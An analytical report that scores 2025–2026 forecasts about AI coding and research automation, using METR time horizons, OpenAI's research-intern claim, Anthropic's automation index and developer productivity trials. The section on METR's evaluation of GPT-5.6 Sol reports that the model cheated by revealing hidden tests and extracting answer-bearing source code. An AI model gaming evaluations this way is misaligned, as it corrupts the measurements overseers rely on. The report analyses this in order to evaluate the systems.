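Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind and Google Research, made a more modest forecast in May 2025. At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, an interviewer asked him how soon an AI could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. Dean said this was probably possible within the next year or so. He added that, besides writing code, the AI would need to do things like run tests and track down performance problems.

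By May 2026 agents routinely did both. Junior engineers tend to get short, well-described assignments and have a senior colleague review the result, and people use coding agents the same way. The forecast therefore looks true if it is only about the assignments. But a junior hire also learns the company's systems and needs less help each month, and neither SWE-bench nor METR's time horizons test for that. At 65 percent, Dean scores 0.12 if only the assignments count and 0.42 if the AI must also develop as a new colleague would. His word "level" favors the first reading, so he did better than Zuckerberg, mainly because he named an easier job and allowed more time.

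### An eight-hour day, worked with numbers

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in September 2025 that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. This is the easiest forecast of the group to test because it specifies a number of hours. But whether it counts as correct depends on the success rate required, which he didn't give in that sentence.

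METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. By that measure, the forecast came true more than four months early. METR gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, an 80 percent horizon of about 3 hours. If "able to" means succeeding 80 percent of the time, the best figure available at the deadline was less than half the predicted length.

It is possible to estimate where the verdict changes. METR's method assumes that success falls off smoothly as tasks get longer:

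odds of success = (*H* ÷ *t*)^*k*

Here *H* is the model's 50 percent horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *k* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so for Mythos Preview the odds are 4 when *t* is 3 hours. If its 50 percent horizon was 12 hours, the same as Opus 4.6's, then (12 ÷ 3)^*k* = 4, so *k* is 1. For an eight-hour task the odds are then 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5 to 1, which is a success rate of 60 percent. Mythos Preview was the stronger model, so its horizon was probably longer. With a 24-hour horizon, the same calculation gives 68 percent.

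The forecast is therefore true for any required success rate up to about 60 or 68 percent and false above that. Schrittwieser was extrapolating METR's chart of 50 percent horizons, so 50 percent is the fairest choice. If his "will" meant a probability of 80 percent, his Brier score is 0.04 and his log score is −0.32. With a required success rate of 80 percent, his scores would be 0.64 and −2.32, which makes the log score 2 bits worse.

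An employer would probably want an AI that succeeds at 80 percent of eight-hour tasks rather than 60 percent. If the AI gets one such task each day, its chance of finishing all five in a week is about 33 percent at the higher rate (0.8⁵) and about 8 percent at the lower one (0.6⁵). These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody steps in to help.

The higher standard, eight hours at 80 percent, was probably met soon afterward. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months for the version METR published that November. At those rates, the eight-hour mark would come five to six months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff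 were using by March 2026. That means August or September, a miss of two or three months.

A time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model runs. A model may finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, or run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. If running time were the test, Schrittwieser's forecast would have come true before he made it, because Devin had already spent more than a day attempting an impossible deployment in the Answer.AI trial.

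The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. So even if AI can do "a full day's work" at 80 percent on METR's suite, it might not yet manage that on a typical engineer's assignments. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published as much detail.

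The table puts the past forecasts side by side. The probabilities are a scorer's translation of the speakers' words.

| Forecast | Probability | Looser test | Brier score | Stricter test | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zuckerberg: mid-level engineer in 2025 | 65% | Writes code at that level when directed. Probably true | 0.12 | Works on projects with a mid-level engineer's independence. False | 0.42 |
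| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | 30% | Output changes at some software companies. True | 0.49 | Output changes at companies generally. Not shown | 0.09 if false |
| Dean: junior engineer by about May 2026 | 65% | Does a junior engineer's assignments. Probably true | 0.12 | Also learns the job over time. Not shown | 0.42 if false |
| Schrittwieser: eight-hour days by mid-2026 | 80% | 50% success on METR's tasks. True | 0.04 | 80% success on METR's tasks. False | 0.64 |

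### The Bun port

The most impressive project of 2026 was the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. In May, AI agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A person porting 1,000 lines a day, which is fast for careful translation, would have needed 535 working days, or more than two years. That is far longer than any time horizon METR has reported.

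The agents could do it partly because a port has an unusually exact specification, the old program, and tests can compare the new program against it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that for a month-long task, the most important question is whether a check like this exists. If it does, the reviewer expects models to reach 50 percent success on such tasks within five years, even if they don't get much larger. A port also divides into thousands of small pieces that agents can translate and check separately, so an agent doesn't need to plan coherently over the years the project would take a person.

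Most engineering work has no finished program to copy, so someone has to decide what to build and whether the result is what users wanted. The person supervising the port also had to choose the project, set up the work and judge when it was good enough, and the line count doesn't measure how much skill that took.

One success also doesn't give a success rate. Anyone who had stopped testing Devin after its first two tasks at Answer.AI would have reported that it never failed. Scoring a claim about a job requires knowing how many comparable projects people gave to agents and how all of them turned out. Anthropic owns Bun and sells coding agents, so it had good reason to publicize this success. Still, the port disproves the claim that AI can only help with small fragments of code, and it suggests that migrating old software may be among the first parts of the job that agents take over almost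 completely.

### Forecasts that fall due this winter

In February 2026 Cherny said that the job title "software engineer" might start to disappear that year. The prediction expires at the end of December, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove it wrong. A few companies could rename their engineers without changing anyone's work, and that would be enough for the title to "start" disappearing. Engineers could also keep the title while their work changed completely. Anthropic itself still measured its output per "engineer" in its November filing. It is better to record Cherny's prediction without scoring it, as with Garman's remark about developers.

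Amodei's forecast is more important and easier to test. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end. That period ends in January 2027. By the report's earlier convention, "might" means a probability of perhaps 30 percent, which makes this forecast weaker than his 90 percent forecast. A month later, he described the third rung of his ladder as AI doing 90 percent of tasks from start to finish. The January forecast sets a lower bar, since "most" requires only more than half.

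The best evidence on Anthropic comes from METR, which examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that research and development was advancing mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. There were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This is evidence that the forecast had not been met by October, even at the company where it should be easiest to meet, though the evidence covers research as well as ordinary software engineering.

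Other evidence from the same investigation seems to favor Amodei. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Taken literally, the top estimate means that AI was saving 92 percent of their time, which counts as "most". METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. Even an accurate figure would not settle the forecast, because if an engineer spends five minutes on every task that used to take an hour, AI is saving 92 percent of the time but doing none of the tasks entirely on its own.

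*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), bears on the word "all". Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Engineers also have to decide what is worth building, and models appear to be much weaker at that than at building something with a clear goal.

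As of December 2026, "all" looks false everywhere, while "most" looks false for the profession as a whole and is uncertain for Anthropic. A reasonable test, which could still be written before the deadline, would take every software task that Anthropic's engineers finish in January 2027 and count those where AI did everything between the assignment and the final approval, including design, testing and deployment. It would weight each task by the hours a person would have needed without AI.

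The result could depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a team finishes 80 tasks that would each take a person one hour and 20 that would each take ten hours, and AI handles all the short ones alone but none of the long ones. AI has then done 80 percent of the tasks but only 29 percent of the work (80 of 280 hours). A company that reported the first number could declare the forecast true while people still did most of the engineering.

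## Scoring research-assistant milestones

Research is harder to grade than code. Tests can show whether a program works, but good researchers often disagree about whether an experiment answered the question or was worth running. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A claim that AI works at the level of a research intern needs an unusually clear test, because the judges may not agree on what counts as good work.

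### How OpenAI described its intern

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an AI research assistant but did not say how anyone would know when it had been reached. On a livestream, Altman spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant", Engadget reports. He called it an internal goal for September 2026 and aimed to run the system on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

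Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the roadmap at the same event. In a translated account, *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, he describes the intern as a system that can use massive computation to significantly speed up researchers' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman on the later goal, a full AI researcher by March 2028. He wanted to "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

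Some listeners took Pachocki's statement as a forecast. A columnist at The Information called it a "very specific prediction" that OpenAI expects to have such a system by September. But "expects" is the columnist's word, and Altman's warning that the company might fail suggests the statement was not a forecast.

Pachocki specified a task length the following spring. According to The Decoder, he told MIT Technology Review that people would be able to give the intern tasks that would take a person a few days. The interview appeared on 20 March in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026).

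Three weeks later a podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached the milestone. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long the system works "mostly autonomously" and how specific its instructions have to be. He expected that in 2026 a system would be able to carry out a researcher's particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, but not that he could tell it to "go solve alignment". He said OpenAI already had the pieces for the more limited kind of work and mostly needed to put them together.

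OpenAI published its definition on 6 September 2026, in the post that also announced success.

| Date | Description of the intern | Length of task | Human help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | An intern-level assistant that speeds up researchers | None given | None given |
| March 2026 | A system to which people can delegate tasks | A few days for "a person" | Implied to be small |
| April 2026 | A system that carries out a specific technical idea | None given, but shorter than for a full researcher | Works "mostly autonomously" |
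| September 2026 | A system that does well-defined research tasks | Includes some that take "a skilled researcher" a few days | Works "under human direction" |

OpenAI therefore settled the length of the tasks five months after it set the goal and about six months before it announced the result, so it did not invent the "few days" to fit what it had built by September. The restriction to well-defined tasks also has a precedent in Pachocki's remark about specific ideas. The final version is slightly stricter in one respect, since a skilled researcher gets more done in a few days than an average person.

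The wording on human help became looser, since a system that works under human direction might need correcting every hour, while one that works mostly autonomously can be left alone for most of a task. OpenAI also never stated in advance how often the system had to succeed, on how many tasks, or who would judge. The September post does not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The published definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that meets it may have existed before OpenAI wrote it. In the March interview, Pachocki said that AI could take experiments that used to need a full week of coding and finish them over a weekend. If that coding counts as a well-defined research task, at least one system could already do a few days' work under direction half a year before the deadline.

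Press reports mostly ignored these gaps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) states the achievement as fact in its headline and changes "a few days" to "several days". Fortune (2026) more carefully wrote that OpenAI had met the goal according to its own metrics.

### OpenAI's evidence

Most of the numbers in the September post measure how much researchers use agents. The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday counts only running time, so a researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours reaches 3.1 whether or not the agents produce anything useful. The ratio had been below 1 until June, so agents' running time per human workday at least tripled in about two and a half months.

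The spending figures have the same limitation. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which allows more experiments with or without agents.

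OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of experiments have grown notably since. One team that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share. Agents were therefore doing several kinds of research work besides writing code, which is relevant to the definition.

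Two results bear directly on whether the intern exists. OpenAI used an AI system to estimate how long each task that researchers had given to agents would take a human, and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths. But over the latest six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

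| OpenAI's figure | What it measures | Bearing on the definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time | None |
| Over $600 a day for the median researcher | Amount of use | None |
| Record experiments per experimenter | Research activity | Weak, since computing power also grew |
| Agent output by type of work | What people delegate | Some. It covers most kinds of research work, with little planning |
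| Rising success rates, January to July | Completed tasks, by length | Direct, but not for tasks of several days |
| Help in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Independence | Direct, mainly for Pachocki's test |

The text of the post gives no success rate for tasks that would take a person days. The longest tasks it discusses take 4 to 8 hours, or at most one working day, while "a few days" means about 24 working hours. OpenAI may have data on multi-day tasks, the part of the definition that makes the claim impressive, but it described no results for them.

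The classifier adds some uncertainty because OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a clear outcome. Suppose researchers assign 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome and 45 of those succeed. The reported rate is 75 percent, but if only 15 of the other 40 succeeded, the true rate is 60 percent. Open-ended research is the work most likely to end without a clear outcome, so leaving out the unclear cases probably overstates the agents' success rate. Researchers were also assigning harder tasks by the summer, which makes the rise in success rates more impressive if the difficulty estimates are sound.

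An intervention could be anything from a one-line clarification to a rescue, and human interns need both. Still, the figure limits how independent the system can be. If agents succeed at 70 percent of 4-to-8-hour tasks, they succeed without help at less than 35 percent. A 24-hour task is as long as four six-hour tasks, and if each six-hour stretch has less than an even chance of going without help, the chance that all four do is less than about 6 percent. This calculation treats the stretches as independent. It also uses a six-month average that includes older models, so the rate in September was probably better. Researchers may also step in because they have changed their minds rather than because the agent is stuck.

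Ramez Naam, whose criticism of METR's chart is discussed earlier, reads a much lower number off OpenAI's chart of success rates: agents working without help reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR's formula gives a rough estimate for longer tasks. If success falls off with length at the rate assumed earlier for Claude Mythos Preview (*k* = 1), agents would finish a 24-hour task unaided about 4 percent of the time. If it falls off half as steeply, they would finish 29 percent of the time. Either would be a poor result for an autonomous researcher. But OpenAI's definition allows human direction, and Naam's reading, which covers only unaided agents, doesn't show whether a person and an agent together can complete a task of a few days.

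### Two unpublished papers

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the experiment that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. An AI agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors graded its work as they would a conference submission. Because the findings were not online, the agent could not have looked them up or learned them in training.

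One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other needed a method for detecting when the input to a model for tables and spreadsheets no longer resembles the data the method was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and access to the open internet. The team stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

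The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, close to those the authors had first tried, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent on the personas paper had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. The agent on the other paper ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days arguing that no detector of the kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called that step "a huge leap". Both agents asked AI reviewers for feedback and received many of the criticisms the human graders later made, but they responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

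The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The survey also produced two forecasts that can be scored. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance of at least a "weak accept", which didn't happen (Brier score 0.09), and a 60 percent chance that the agents would find something of interest to the authors, which they did (0.16).

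This experiment tests OpenAI's goal for 2028 better than it tests the intern goal. Pachocki's intern starts from a researcher's particular idea, while these agents had to find the idea, decide what would count as evidence and notice when an approach had failed. An intern would also see a supervisor during those six days. A supervisor who checked in on the first evening could have told the personas agent to go back to the methods it had skipped. The successful engineering therefore supports OpenAI's claim about the intern, while the rejections are better evidence of how far the system is from working alone.

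One of the failures does count against an intern, because even the most modest version of the job includes following explicit instructions. The agents lost track of theirs as the days passed. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, blind graders seem unlikely to have accepted the papers, since both graders were confident and the papers had basic faults. It is harder to say whether other questions would have gone better.

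A different objection comes from Paleka, who argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that a laboratory can speed up its research without automating whole projects, so such tests of autonomous research are a poor guide to how fast it is accelerating. This matters for the October roadmap, which described the intern by how much it would speed people up. OpenAI writes that many of its staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but does not estimate by how much.

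### METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June and did not believe it would enable fully automated AI research and development. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, because its own measurement of the model had failed. The judgment does not contradict OpenAI's claim, since full automation is a much higher standard than intern-level work.

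The measurement failed because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks it used its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50 percent time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts. The last column applies METR's formula, again with *k* = 1, to a 24-hour task.

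| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Implied success on a 24-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 32% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 75% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Over 92% |

METR does not consider any of the three horizons robust, and the last column, which is based on them, is no more reliable. The spread is useful mainly as a warning about automatic grading. A classifier given only the test results would count a cheat as a success, and the post doesn't explain how OpenAI's classifier handles this. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind by Claude, so the problem varies by model or by task.

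They also repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and again produced an underpowered study with no new contribution. It improved on Claude's attempt by finding real data instead of using artificial data.

None of these tests used the models that OpenAI's researchers had in September, when the company was working with the more capable GPT-6 Astra. The outside results could therefore be out of date as evidence about the intern, and so could OpenAI's own success rates, which stop in July. The September post does not name the system that met the goal, and OpenAI has not published numbers that would show whether Astra made the difference.

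### Verdicts on the research intern

| Reading of the goal | Verdict for September 2026 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's published definition | Probably met | Requires only some tasks of a few days, with human direction and no stated success rate |
| Pachocki's test: specific instructions | Probably met | Agents reliably carry out the engineering for a given idea |
| Pachocki's test: days of mostly autonomous work | Not shown, and doubtful | Most successful 4–8 hour tasks involved human help |
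| Significantly speeds up researchers (October roadmap) | Plausible | Heavy and growing use, but no measured speed-up |
| An ordinary research intern | Not shown, and doubtful | Weak judgment and instruction-following over several days |

In ordinary usage, a research intern is a student or recent graduate who joins a team for a few months and takes on a small project. Supervisors expect the intern to ask fewer questions as the weeks go by, notice when a result looks wrong, and propose what to try next. Many interns never produce a publishable paper, so the two rejections do not by themselves rule out this reading. The failure to change course, the forgotten instructions, and the lack of evidence that the system learns a team's work over time are more serious. But the agents can also run hundreds of experiments in six days, which no intern can do, so "intern" does not describe their unusual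 mix of strengths very well.

Giving Altman a Brier score for any of this would be misleading. He would get 0.49 if "plausible" means 30 percent, but 0.12 if it means 65 percent, which is the fairer reading if OpenAI really expected to succeed, as The Information's columnist wrote. Whether his score was good or bad would therefore depend on the columnist's choice of verb. It is better to record the goal as a target that OpenAI probably reached, on a test that was partly public beforehand and that OpenAI graded itself.

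### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is a broader measure. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The estimated share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The February figure partly eases the concern about self-rating, which sounds like the main weakness. The true share of work led by Claude was close to zero that month, so a rater that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10 percent of the work that people led would have reported at least 10 percent. The reported share was less than 1 percent. If Anthropic used the same rater and standard in both months, false credit can explain very little of the 26 percent. This argument fails if the rating model changed, or if newer versions of Claude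 write about their work in a way that makes them sound more in charge.

A bigger problem is that "leads" could mean that Claude chooses each experiment after a person picks the question, or that it runs a long list of experiments a person wrote. The result also depends on whether Anthropic weighted tasks by the hours they take.

The index has no score because it isn't a forecast. It is still relevant to Anthropic's most ambitious forecast, because Redwood Research requires three abilities for "powerful AI", and the first is running AI research with virtually no human help.

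### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and as of December 2026 it has not arrived. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people there too.

The forecast could still come true, because Redwood's test runs until the start of July 2027. If Claude's share in the index follows an S-shaped curve through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, it will reach half in October 2026, 90 percent around the end of January 2027 and 99 percent around the end of May. But a curve through two points is very weak evidence, and the last few percent of the work will probably be the hardest to automate. Leading work under supervision also falls short of needing virtually no help, and research is only one of the three abilities.

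If powerful AI does not arrive by the end of 2026, the odds that it arrives by early 2027 should fall, even without other new evidence. Suppose Anthropic's forecast meant a 50 percent chance in all, split evenly between late 2026 and early 2027. Ruling out late 2026 removes 25 percentage points, so the chance of arrival in early 2027 becomes 25 out of the remaining 75, or 33 percent. The final score should still use the original 50 percent, since that was the forecast.

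### Very small discoveries

OpenAI also forecast that AI would be able to make very small discoveries in 2026. This has almost certainly come true. In April, Pachocki said that OpenAI had already taken some "minor but I think quite impactful ideas" from GPT-5.2 Pro, and pointed to progress in research-level mathematics.

The rejected papers of Kirgis and colleagues include a finding that outsiders judged. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. Claude found that training only on the style of such answers, without the harmful content, did not have this effect. The team called the result potentially interesting and counterintuitive, but the paper containing it was still rejected, so the result is a fair example of a very small discovery.

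The forecast, made at 65 percent, has a Brier score of 0.12, but it deserves little credit. "Very small" has no lower limit, so almost any new result would have proved it right. To be useful, the forecast needed a threshold, such as a result that specialists who did not work on it would cite.

### Measures that could settle such claims

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. The history of CORE-Bench, which requires an AI to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results, supports this. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, yet Claude Opus 4.8 still could not produce a publishable paper of its own in the shadow evaluation.

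The fullest list of alternatives is in Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, who propose 14 metrics and recommend using several together because each one has gaps. Some would be fairly easy for a company to collect:

- how researchers divide their time between tasks
- how many researchers the company employs
- how it distributes its computing power
- how much of its research spending goes to capital, such as computing, and how much to people

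The last of these shows why one number is rarely enough to score a milestone. If a researcher costs $4,000 a working day, $600 of daily agent use at OpenAI's customer prices is 13 percent of the combined cost, and $7,000 is 64 percent. The share could rise because a company is replacing labor with AI, or because researchers have become careless about how many agents they leave running.

The strongest proposed metric is a randomized trial, in which a company randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares the results. It would test the October 2025 interpretation of the intern milestone because it measures how much faster people work. Such trials require much more effort than staff surveys, and Chan and colleagues suggest starting with surveys and evaluations. However, the Slack polls at Anthropic showed how unreliable quick answers can be. For commercially sensitive figures,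 Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry totals. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also lists signs of progress inside companies separately from benchmarks.

METR wants outsiders to do part of this work. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes analyzing how much AI automation is accelerating capability growth inside a developer. METR has already published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). Access of this kind usually comes with conditions. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation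 as robust formal oversight.

Testing the intern claim would take a much smaller study. OpenAI could list every research task from one month that its staff expected to take a skilled person between two and five days, and let an outside group draw 50 at random. Researchers who had not worked on the tasks would judge the system's results, including those without a clear outcome, and check for cheating. They would report separately how many tasks succeeded with no intervention, with one, and with more. If 35 of the 50 succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 56 and 81 percent. That range is narrow enough to show whether the system usually completes such tasks, and the intervention counts would be enough to score Pachocki's test too.

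## Comparing with forecasts whose terms were fixed in advance

Anyone scoring a forecast from an interview has to decide afterwards what the speaker meant. Zuckerberg's forecast of a mid-level engineer gets a Brier score of 0.12 on one reading and 0.42 on another, and both scores are based on a probability he never stated. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the question, the measure and the deadline before asking people for numerical forecasts. Everyone answers the same question, so a scorer can also compare forecasters.

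The drawback is a narrower range of subjects. A question needs an answer that somebody will publish by the deadline, and for AI that mostly means benchmark scores and company revenue. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey had eleven questions, covering five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks, revenue and public opinion. None asked how much of anyone's work AI would do. METR's 2025 trial of software developers is a rare exception, because it measured time spent on real work and collected forecasts of the result.

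### A trial that contradicted every forecast

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

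The developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests. METR measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| Source | Change in time | Time with AI |
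| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The developers' forecast missed by 43 percentage points and the experts' by nearly 60. The measured result is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and METR's confidence interval runs from a 2 percent to a 39 percent slowdown. But even if the true slowdown were 2 percent, the developers' forecast would have been 26 points too optimistic.

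METR described the projects and the study's design to the experts and paid them according to the squared error of their forecasts, which gave them some reason to be careful. The machine-learning group included people from frontier AI companies. But all 88 experts forecast the same result, so their forecasts amount to only one test of their shared view.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and using it hardly changed their minds. This is a reason not to settle productivity forecasts with surveys that ask people how much faster they feel, such as Anthropic's staff surveys.

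Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was also unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and it did not have access to unwritten information about the projects. Several of these conditions would not apply to someone starting a small project, so the trial does not show that early-2025 tools slowed programmers in general.

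### Whether the slowdown still holds

METR began another experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time they spent on tasks by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

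METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

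Withholding a few tasks can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would take equally long without AI, and she withholds one that AI would have let her finish in half the time. If AI saves 4 percent of the time on the four tasks she submits, it would save about 13 percent on all five.

Some evidence suggests that AI would have sped up the missing tasks more than those measured. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. Even the larger figure is far from the halving in the example.

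The original trial had some of the same bias. One participant writes, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that he kept important or daunting tasks out of the study in case he had to do them without AI. He also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the slowdown three months later.

The 19 percent slowdown remains the best estimate for experienced developers using early-2025 tools on their own large projects, but it is a poor guide to 2026. METR thinks that AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but its data are very weak evidence of how much. Even with newer tools, the estimated saving for returning developers in the follow-up is 18 percent, well below the 38 and 39 percent that experts forecast for the older tools.

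Opinion surveys continue to give much higher figures. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in March 2025, but it measured speed rather than value and had different participants. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Another survey in March 2027 could show whether people's estimates had risen as they forecast, but not whether the value of their work had.

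### What 421 people expected of 2025

The website AI Digest ran the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The table leaves out the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, which asked for probabilities.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
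| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' reference score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software fixes | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
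| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

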